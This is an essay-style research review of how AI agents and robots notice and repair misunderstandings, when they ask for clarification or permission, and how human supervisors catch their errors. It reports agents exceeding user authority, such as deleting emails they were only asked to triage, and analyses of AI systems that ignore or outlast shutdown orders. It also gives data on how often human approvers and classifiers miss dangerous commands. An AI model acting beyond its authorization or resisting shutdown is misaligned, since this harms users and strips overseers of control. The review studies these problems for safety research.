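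An agent can only compare the readings of a request that it has thought of. One way to find more is to give a model the same request many times and see whether its answers agree. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this that ran each request 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. It could work well, but it took 20 times as much computation, and in some cases none of the 20 answers was right. Even when the answers agree, they may all rest on the same wrong assumption if the user left out a relevant fact.

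The user's reaction can also be a sign that the system has misunderstood. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant that helped people schedule meetings from their email. It disappeared if the user said "go away", and waited longer for an answer if it heard "hmmm".

Rephrasing could be more informative. Suppose users rephrase their request 50% of the time when an agent has misunderstood them and 5% of the time when it hasn't. If the agent misunderstands one request in ten, a rephrasing raises the probability of a misunderstanding from 10% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. These rates are invented, and real ones would vary between users. Annoyance is probably a weaker sign, since people often hide it, as the customer-service chats showed. It also tends to come after the agent has acted.

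### Corrections that fit no known goal

People sometimes correct a robot by pushing it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. In one example, the robot considers three things the person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. If the person instead wants the cup kept away from their body, an ordinary robot takes their guidance as evidence for whichever of its three goals fits least badly.

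Designers usually fix $\beta$, the reliability number in the noisy-choice formula, in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate it along with the goal:

$$P(g, \beta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g, \beta)\,P(g, \beta)$$

After each movement $a$, the robot works out how likely that movement was under every combination of goal and $\beta$, and updates its probabilities. If one goal explains the movement well, the combination of that goal and a high $\beta$ becomes more likely. If no goal explains it well, a low $\beta$ fits best whatever the goal, because someone with a low $\beta$ might do almost anything. Once the most likely $\beta$ is below a set threshold for every goal, the robot can stop and ask what the person wants.

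Suppose the robot's arm can take four paths. For someone who cares about the table, path 1 is worth 1, path 3 is worth 0.2 and the others are worth nothing. For someone who cares about the laptop, only path 2 is worth anything. The person pushes the arm onto path 3 five times because it is the farthest from their body. If the robot starts with even odds on the two goals and fixes $\beta$ at 3, it becomes 94% sure that the person cares about the table. If it instead starts with even odds on $\beta$ being 3 or 0 as well, it becomes about 99.9% sure that $\beta$ is 0, meaning that neither goal explains the pushes.

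Bobu and colleagues found the same pattern with the cups. After an ideal demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the right goal with the highest available $\beta$. It identified the same goal with less confidence after a real person's shakier demonstration. After a simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, the robot assigned almost equal probability to every goal, at the lowest values of $\beta$.

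A robot can't tell from a low $\beta$ alone whether the person has an unknown goal or is moving at random. Five identical pushes suggest a goal, but $\beta$ doesn't capture that repetition. A longer list of goals can also make a missing goal harder to detect, since one of the listed goals is more likely to fit any particular push by accident. The robot would then need a large and varied set of corrections to find that no single listed goal fits them all.

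Bobu and colleagues suggest that some robots could ignore corrections they can't explain. That seems risky, because the person may have a reason for the correction that the designers never thought of.

### A robot that knows when to ask

Ren and colleagues developed a different method, KnowNo, for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose a kitchen robot sees a plastic bowl and a metal bowl, and someone tells it to "place the bowl in the microwave". KnowNo works like this:

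1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the program records the probability it gave to each one.
3. The program discards every option with a probability below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The researchers collect 400 practice situations in which they know what the person wanted. They score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. To keep the right option at least 85% of the time, the basic method takes the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least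 10%. If the model gave 60% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one, the robot would keep both and ask which one the person wants.

In the kitchen tests, the target was for the robot to choose a correct plan 85% of the time. It did so 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked in 67% of cases. In a version without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 reached the same target but needed help in 86% of cases, partly because it was biased toward the letters D and E. A worse model therefore leads to more questions instead of more mistakes. On a task with several steps, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials, and its plans were correct 76% of the time.

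The guarantee applies on average across situations like the practice ones, so it may not hold for a new user with unusual habits. It also assumes that the person answers correctly.

A later method for agents that use software tools separates the model's own uncertainty from details the user left out, such as the date of a booking (Manan Suri and colleagues, cited in Pochampally's *DelegationBench*, 2026). Asking the user helps with a missing date, but an agent that is only unsure of itself may be able to settle the matter by checking a file.

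### When is a question worth its cost?

KnowNo treats all errors alike, so putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl counts as much as microwaving metal. An agent should need more confidence to act when a mistake would do more harm.

Suppose the right action is worth 1. A question costs 0.5 and always leads to the right action, so asking is worth 0.5. A wrong action costs 20 if it is permanent and 2 if the user can reverse it. If $p$ is the probability that the agent has understood correctly and $L$ is the cost of a wrong action, the agent should act without asking only if

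$$p - (1-p)L > 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L + 0.5}{L + 1}.$$

This gives a threshold of about 97.6% for a permanent action and 83.3% for a reversible one.

| Confidence | Value of acting if permanent | Value of acting if reversible | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −3.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 98% | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

An agent that is 90% confident it has understood a request should still ask before it permanently deletes files, but it can move them to the Trash without asking. It can often avoid a question by choosing an action that the user can undo.

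As in the earlier Downloads calculation, an overconfident agent can follow this rule and still delete the wrong files.

LookOut made the same kind of decision. When the user opened an email, it estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. It needs a second, lower threshold for asking, because the user may not want any help. If a useful question gains 0.5 and an unwanted one loses 0.5, LookOut should do nothing when the probability is below 50%.

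Horvitz points out that the harm from a wrong choice and the thresholds for acting depend on the situation. For example, unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, so the assistant should be surer before it acts. LookOut also let users set the thresholds. When it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, which was less useful than showing the right day but better than showing a wrong one.

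### The off-switch game

A similar calculation applies to whether an AI system should let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know the action's value to them, $U$.

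If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, because the person allows only good actions. If the robot decides by itself, it can expect at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$, which is never higher. Suppose again that the robot is 90% sure that the action is worth 1, and that otherwise the action is worth −20. Acting is then worth −1.1 and switching off is worth 0, but waiting is worth 0.9. As long as the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad, it does best by waiting and leaving the off switch enabled.

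When a robot waits for approval, it is in effect asking a permission question about an action it already has in mind. With a clarifying question, it asks for a missing fact instead. That fact can lead the robot to the right action, whereas a refusal of permission leaves the job undone. If asking either question subtracts 0.5 from the payoff and the robot is only 50% sure, a permission question is worth nothing on average, but a clarifying question is still worth 0.5.

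### When the case for deferring weakens

People don't always decide correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. A smaller error rate can matter too. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a robot that is 90% sure should still wait, which is now worth 0.61, but a robot that is more than about 99.4% sure does better by acting at once. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with a fallible person will defer only if it is uncertain.

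Making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants defers to people more but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The argument also assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the ways it could be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the AI count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever the person knows, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop.

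The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. Forcing the AI to obey shutdown orders raises the average to 0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid the point at which the order takes effect.

The robot arm's problem has worse consequences here. An AI that considers only wrong explanations can treat a correction as noise. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI might decide that they are biased against admitting their plain tastes.

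Carey describes a partial safeguard from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), in which the robot follows orders at first, then checks whether its model of the person would have predicted them. The paper found that a robot whose model includes extra, irrelevant features can still do better than one that obeys blindly. But the paper recommends erring on the side of obedience, because mistakes in the model can easily change what the robot does.

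Even a rational person and an AI with the right goal may do better if the AI sometimes acts unasked. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an agent that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the agent knows which one the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

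| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user should say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs code written for the old system without asking and asks only about code written for the new one. If the agent could tell the user what the code was for, the user could refuse both bad combinations, and the average would rise to 2. "May I run this?" is therefore a poor question, because it leaves out what the agent knows. However, Garber and colleagues prove that adding a limited channel of communication can make the agent defer less under the best strategy.

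In longer tasks, if a person can only approve a proposal or shut the robot down, a shutdown also prevents the robot from suggesting something better. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that the robot's best strategy may then be to ignore the shutdown, drop the rejected action and propose another. Adding a third reply, "wait", removes this incentive because the person can reject one action without ending the task.

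### Models ask less when they have to act

Pochampally used DelegationBench to test how ten current models choose between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact, and refusing. Each of the 156 scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. One instruction is to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. In one version the proposed action moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, and in another it deletes the thumbnail permanently. Asking for permission would suit the second version. Asking for a missing fact would suit a case where the user mentions final_report.pdf and two files have that name.

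In a follow-up, the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools and could ask the user questions at any point. Every model asked less often than when it had judged a proposed action in the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its attempts at the task. Its judgements had agreed with the human annotators more than any other model's, but they were a poor guide to whether it would ask while doing the task.

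It isn't clear why the models asked less. When they had to act, they no longer saw the proposed action, the response format was different, and nothing mentioned permission. Some may also have found a safer action that didn't need approval. Models used the proposed tool in only 60 to 84% of attempts, so asking less doesn't necessarily mean they were more reckless.

The human labels are also a weak standard. Three computer-science students labeled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on 79. Their agreement on whether to act was 0.543, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it fell to 0.437 when they also had to choose between the other responses. A majority chose asking for a missing fact in only eight scenarios, too few to compare the models' clarifying questions.

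By this standard, the models made mistakes in both directions. They acted in 20 to 59% of the cases where most annotators wouldn't have, and held back in 19 to 29% of the cases where most would have acted. But agreement with the annotators can be misleading. A simple keyword rule, written by someone who had seen the scenarios, agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet the rule's answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in something important, such as whether the user could undo the action, while the models responded as intended in 46 to 71% of pairs.

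The follow-up also showed why the type of question matters. The researchers answered every question from a model with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then went ahead in 97.5% of cases when it had asked a simple permission question, but in only 33.3% when it had asked about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer "now or later?"

### Actions beyond the user's authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go further than the user allowed. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases. In one example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent deletes some of them, much as Summer Yue's agent did. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs overall, and in 10.5 to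 26.6% depending on the combination. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

An agent that posts a reply under the user's name may have misread the request, or may have understood the limits and ignored them. The benchmark counts both cases, so its rates don't measure misunderstanding alone. It also looks only for particular forbidden actions in each task, so it could miss others.

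Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the violations, since an agent that is being careful in a particular run may be more likely to both ask and stay within its limits. The simulated user was also always available and refused the forbidden action whenever an agent proposed it, whereas a real person might be busy or approve without reading.

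### Training models to ask

A model's training can affect when it asks, because the rewards set their own penalties for questions and mistakes. Suppose a right action earns 1, a question subtracts 0.5 and a wrong action earns nothing. Then $L$ is 0, the threshold falls to 50%, and the model does best by guessing whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Penalising unnecessary questions, as Anthropic did when it trained Mythos 5, lowers the threshold further unless the training also penalises bad guesses. Rewarding every question would make the model ask too often.

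Pochampally cites work by Jiale Zhao and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning, guided by scoring rubrics, to teach models when to ask for clarification and what to ask. But in this kind of research, a question is a way to get information, so a model could learn to ask clarifying questions well and still not seek permission for an action it fully understands.

Written rules may be an easier way to get a model to ask permission. When a policy stated what needed approval, the three models Pochampally tested made the right choice 97.3 to 100% of the time, and their few mistakes were all unnecessary questions. A company could use a written rule for deletions or payments without retraining its model. Such a rule would help less with a request like "clean up", where the hard part is working out what the user would want to approve.

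A system can also ask too many questions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. With the values used above, three separate questions subtract 1.5, which is more than the finished job is worth.

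An agent can reduce that burden by combining its questions or remembering the answers. Bansal and colleagues describe an assistant that repeatedly drafts similar follow-up emails for the same person. It shouldn't keep asking about tone and length once the user has made those preferences clear, but it should still ask when a new situation leaves it unsure.

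## How are misunderstandings repaired once someone notices them?

Even an agent that asks sensible questions will sometimes deliver the wrong thing. Someone then has to find where the two parties' ideas differ, word a correction, and check that the other party understood it. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) calls these diagnostic, repair and coordination work. At present the user usually does all three.

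### One poster, three jobs

A user asks an AI system to make a science-camp poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system returns a poster with bright colours and cartoons, but the user had pictured bold shapes and much less text. Either poster would be a fair response to the request.

The user first has to work out what went wrong. The poster looks too childish, but the trouble could be the colours, the lettering, the cartoons or the amount of text, and the system hasn't shown which of these it intended. A human designer would help, perhaps by sketching two alternatives and asking which is closer to what the user wants.

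The user then has to write a correction. For a poster, "Make it less childish" is easy to type, but it could remove colours the user liked and leave the text as long as before. Subramonyam and colleagues call this collateral change. The user might do better to add a fact (children will see the poster from across a school hallway), suggest a comparison (a children's museum, not a birthday party) or state a priority (readability over novelty). A comparison helps someone who can't name the fault, but it leaves the system more room to guess wrong again.

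Finally, the user has to check the new version. Suppose the text is shorter and the shapes are bolder, but the camp's dates have disappeared. The system has made the requested changes but introduced a new error. Even a perfect second poster wouldn't show how much the system had understood. It may have cut the text only because it was told to, in which case a matching leaflet could be as crowded as the first poster.

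The system only redrew the poster. It could also have listed the qualities it was aiming for, previewed what each correction would change, or pointed out that the user's examples didn't fit its interpretation. Subramonyam and colleagues haven't tested their framework on users, so we don't know whether this help would save people more effort than it takes to read.

There is some evidence that users do most of the repair work. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology companies. They describe exchanges that look collaborative because they go back and forth, but the person does nearly all the work of spotting and correcting errors. In the coding logs, too, developers prompted most of the visible repairs, although agents may have caught other errors before anyone complained.

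### A puzzle neither side can see whole

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) presents a task that a pair can hardly finish without repairing misunderstandings. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces and types instructions for recreating it. The other, the Worker, follows them using a set of 24 pieces, many of them alike. The same four pieces return in new arrangements, so a pair that agrees to call one of them "the spiral" can save effort later. Human pairs in older experiments did this, and needed fewer words and clarifications as they went on.

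Forty people, half as Helpers and half as Workers, each did a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a snapshot of the board whenever the Worker sent a message, while in the rest the Helper had only the Worker's words.

Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles, but neither group solved more with practice. Human pairs in earlier studies made up for a missing shared view by talking more. Unexpectedly, these pairs used about as many words with or without it, and they made fewer clarifications and repairs without it, even though they needed more.

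The chat logs suggest why. In one exchange, the AI was the Helper and couldn't see the board. When the person asked, "is that right?", the AI replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece without asking them to describe the board. In another exchange, a person had the AI place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the AI placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to repeat the instruction. Poelitz and colleagues report that the AI often failed to clarify when asked and often kept its old assumptions after a correction, but they judged this from reading the logs rather than counting cases.

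I would treat the second example with more caution than the first.

The AI may have forgotten the correction, or it may have taken "rotate this piece" to apply only to that puzzle, which is reasonable when the arrangement has changed. A good partner would have asked, "Rotated, like last time?"

People adapted to the AI more than it adapted to them. The AI kept writing full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people shortened theirs to "the checkerboard". Some human Helpers also adopted the identification numbers that the AI used for the pieces, and typed instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers are unambiguous, but some people had to remember which number referred to which piece.

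GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. The study also had no human pairs, so its comparisons with people rely on earlier experiments, many of which used speech.

### How much should a correction change?

A correction can apply to one action, to the system's estimate of what the person wants from the task, or to everything the system does from then on. Suppose the user sees the agent about to delete an exported report from the Downloads folder and types "not that one". If the agent spares only that file, the user has to repeat the correction for any other report on the list, as developers may have had to when errors recurred across coding sessions. A better response is to infer that the user wants to keep exported reports and to check the rest of the list again. A lasting rule never to delete exports would go too far and could cause new mistakes, such as filling the disk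 with files nobody wants.

Roboticists have studied this problem in detail because someone who corrects a robot by pushing it uses no words. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee too high above a table, so a person pushes it down. An ordinary robot yields to the push but then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. The robot in the paper instead treats the push as evidence about the goal.

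The robot scores each path on features such as closeness to the table and how upright the cup stays. It gives each feature a weight and plans the path with the best weighted total. After a push, it bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the force, assumes that the person would prefer this new path, and updates the weights:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

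Here $\hat\theta$ is the list of weights, $\xi_r$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_h$ is the bent path, and $\Phi$ gives a path's total for each feature. $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push. A feature gains weight if the bent path has more of it than the planned path.

Suppose the weights start at 0 for closeness to the table and 1 for an upright cup, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The push raises the closeness total by 4, but it also twists the robot's wrist, which lowers the uprightness total by 2. The new weights are 0.4 and 0.8. The robot has learned to carry the cup lower, as the person wanted, but it has also learned that spilling the coffee matters less.

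One remedy is for the robot to assume that each push is meant to correct a single feature. It then updates only the feature that changed most, which gives weights of 0.4 and 1 here. But if the accidental twist had changed the uprightness total by 5, the robot would have learned only from the accident.

Losey and colleagues compared the two methods with 12 people. Changing one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and to a more accurate final goal when both the cup's angle and its distance from the table needed correcting. When only the distance was wrong, this method preserved the angle better but learned the distance less well.

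A robot can also apply a correct lesson too widely. After a person pushes it closer to one table, it will move closer to a second table as well. Losey and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it usually is, but it could be a mistake if the second table has a laptop on it. If none of the robot's features distinguishes the two tables, it can't learn a rule that applies to only one. Losey and colleagues also point out that people's goals can change from day to day, which is a good reason not to treat a push as a permanent setting.

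A series of corrections can show what someone wants better than any single correction. For example, a person might lift a robot's arm over an obstacle and then press it back down. If the robot interpreted each push separately, it might conclude that the person had changed their mind. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* that people conveyed their goals better when the robot considered the sequence of pushes than when it treated each push as independent or looked only at the final path.

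Correcting a misunderstanding doesn't undo the damage it has already caused. *Responding to and Recovering from Mistakes during Collaboration* (Garland, Lesh and Rich, 2003) describes a tutoring program that makes recovery an explicit part of its shared plan with the student. If a student pressed an engine's "engage" button too soon, the program looked for a nearly correct plan that would explain the action. It then added recovery as a step, guided the student through it, and announced when they could return to starting the engine. An agent that has deleted the wrong file could do the same for its own mistake. But an assistant can also misread a user by undoing something she meant to do. In one of the paper's examples, a user opens a window to check her stocks, and an assistant trying to help closes it because it is in the way of their shared task.

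### Can a model correct itself?

A model can sometimes find its own mistakes, such as the sign error in the geometry problem that Du and colleagues studied. But when Jie Huang and colleagues asked language models in 2023 to review their answers to reasoning questions, without telling them whether the answers were right, the models often did no better on the second attempt and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Those models predate the ones that reason at length before answering, so the result is a poor guide to how well current models catch their mistakes.

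A misreading is harder to catch by rereading, even for a better model, because the second reading may start from the same wrong assumption, as the agent's summary of its work in the Downloads folder did. If a project file would expose the error, the agent can open it, but it is then using new information, not reflection alone. Review can't supply a missing fact that only the user knows.

Other errors fall between these cases. A model could correct them with what it already has, if it asked itself the right question. One example is Claude Opus 4.7's assumption that it was allowed to attack a real company. A developer could build such questions into an agent's routine, but the agent would probably still miss misreadings that the developer hadn't anticipated.

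### When the person has the wrong picture

A robot can get better at understanding people without becoming more predictable to them. In an earlier experiment by Losey and colleagues, people rated the robot that learned from their pushes at 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for an ordinary robot, but they didn't find it any more predictable. One participant thought a hard enough push sometimes made it "fall into another mode".

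The simplest way to expose a misunderstanding is to have the system restate the request, as some practitioners interviewed by Vishwarupe and colleagues did. The restatement is useful only if it is more specific than the original request. A user can't tell from "I will clean up the generated files" whether the system has misunderstood, but can object to "I will permanently delete 40 files, including six exported reports." A preview that lists the files is even better.

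A robot can reveal its plan through the way it moves. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they knew the goal, while legible motion lets them work out the goal early. If a robot is reaching for the left of two cups that stand close together, a straight path is predictable, but at first it could lead to either cup. Swinging out to the left takes slightly longer, but the person can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for.

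This is inverse planning with the roles reversed, since the robot now estimates what the person will infer from its behaviour. It looks for a path $\xi$ with a high score on

$$\frac{\int P(g \mid \xi_{0:t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

where $P(g \mid \xi_{0:t})$ is the probability that an observer would give to the true goal $g$ after seeing the path up to time $t$, and $f(t)$ gives more weight to earlier moments. Say we check three moments and weight them 3, 2 and 1. If the observer's probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95 for the straight path and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98 for the curved one, the scores are 0.61 and 0.86. The robot can overdo it, though. A very wide swing would look strange whichever cup it was reaching for.

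### Explaining only the difference

Sometimes a person can see what a robot is doing but not why. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should look for differences between its model and the person's, and explain those that make its plan look wrong, instead of only justifying the plan in terms of its own model.

One example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To move a block, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. Someone who doesn't know about the tipping problem expects it to skip the tuck. If each step counts as 1, the robot's plan totals 4 in the person's model and the plan they expected totals 3. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses this kind of difference to measure how puzzling a plan is.

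An explanation changes the person's model so that the robot's plan makes sense, and the aim is to make as few changes as possible. Here the person only needs to learn that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. The three-step plan is then impossible in the person's model, and the robot's plan becomes the best one. The person still doesn't know that the torso has to be down, or that tucking the arm also lowers it, but doesn't need either fact to understand the plan.

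The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. If they later learn that the torso must be down, but not that tucking lowers it, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong again. Explaining at the start that tucking also lowers the torso would prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore distinguish sufficient explanations from longer ones that still work whichever remaining differences between the models the person learns about.

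A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain its plan by choosing one closer to what the person expects, which *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) calls explicable planning. That wouldn't help here, because the plan the person expects could topple the robot.

Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already knew the person's model, which it rarely would. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot learns about that model through dialogue, but the method assumes that both sides are truthful and communicate perfectly. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict the difference between the person's model and the robot's from the person's question and the robot's data. This requires less from the person, but the prediction could be a misreading.

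The 2017 method also only changes the person's model to match the robot's, never the reverse, which is appropriate if the robot is right. But an agent that wrongly believed payment retries were harmless could give the shop owner an explanation that met every formal requirement, and the shop would still charge customers twice. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could dispute an explanation and correct the robot's model instead, but their method does not include this.

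### Cooking with an AI partner

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when a person and an AI agent try to read each other while they work. In a game based on *Overcooked*, 68 people made burgers with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. Each person played three games with an agent that had a module for inferring its partner's habits and plans, and three with one that didn't. Some pairs could send messages in both directions, some in one direction and some not at all. These are the average best scores:

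| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module didn't significantly change the scores when the agent worked with people, although it had raised the average from 115.5 to 136 points when the partner was a simple program. People may have adapted to whichever agent they had, which a fixed program couldn't do. They felt that the agent with the module understood them somewhat better, and they judged this mostly by whether it did useful work that they weren't already doing.

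Pairs who could send messages in both directions scored lowest. People said that sending messages added to their work and that the agent's messages were hard to follow while cooking. But most of those who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, so there was very little two-way conversation that could have lowered their scores. To send one, they had to choose from 11 fixed messages with the mouse while controlling the chef with the keyboard. They could also see everything the agent did, so a message would often have told them little.

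The experiment is therefore weak evidence against two-way communication in general. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 13 to 16 points, about the value of one lettuce burger, and each group had only 16 to 18 people.

The later puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues suggests that words matter more when partners can't see each other's work. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, is further evidence that an AI partner can learn a lot from someone's actions about what they want.

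### Misunderstandings and trust

People may put less effort into repair if they have stopped trusting their partner. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 126 people planned and wrote material for an astronomy column with a partner, either an AI system or a person working for the researchers. At one point the partner left out important information, and at another made an ambiguous remark such as "You should know what I mean." People can ask about missing information, but they may not notice that they have misinterpreted an ambiguous remark.

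The results section reports that ambiguity harmed communication, performance and trust more than omission did, and that its effect on trust was slightly stronger with an AI partner. The abstract instead attributes the loss of trust to the AI's omissions. It is hard to tell from this design which is right, because each person experienced both kinds of misunderstanding but filled in the trust questionnaire only once, at the end. Asking about trust after each misunderstanding would have been a better test.

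## How many misreadings do human supervisors catch?

A supervisor is a person with the task and the power to check, stop or correct an AI system, and for most agents that person is the user. Someone supervising the agent in the Downloads folder could have protected the reports at four points. They could have set a rule beforehand against permanent deletion, refused the delete command when the agent proposed it, watched the agent and stopped it partway, or checked its work afterwards and restored the reports from a copy, if one existed.

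| When the supervisor steps in | What they must see | What they must know | What they need time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the action will do, such as which files it deletes | That the reports matter and deletion is permanent | A decision before every action, perhaps hundreds of times a day |
| Setting rules in advance | Which future actions a rule would cover | Which of those actions they would refuse | A few minutes, before the work starts |
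| Watching and interrupting | What the agent is doing now | What it ought to be doing instead | Stopping the agent before it does damage |
| Reviewing afterwards | A record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account | What the result should look like | As long as they like, though the damage may be permanent |

Nobody knows what share of all misreadings supervisors catch, because finding out would require counting the ones they missed. However, experimenters can plant errors and count how many of them people stop. In the two experiments described below, people stopped about 14% of dangerous commands and between 40 and 60% of actions that went beyond the assigned task.

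### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback as approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless, so Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

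An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed 116, and testers had stopped only 6 of those, about 5%. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, and people would probably check a command more carefully if it could wipe their own database. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the classifier the default in August 2026. The 89% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, and as Willison pointed out, the classifier still lets 11% of the dangerous ones through.

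Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap even if both methods were equally good.

Spotting a dangerous command also differs from spotting a misreading. Anyone who knows the command can see the danger, but deleting forty files from a Downloads folder looks like ordinary tidying, and only the user knows that six of them matter. A real user therefore has information that the testers lacked, but less reason to be alarmed.

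Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections are probably refinements, which are easy to make before the work has started. But a plan is also written in terms that the user can compare with what they want. Someone can object to "remove old exports to free up space" much more easily than to a line of code with a long file path.

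### Trusting the system instead of checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. People may follow the system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Unlike approval fatigue, which builds up with repetition, automation bias can affect even the first decision.

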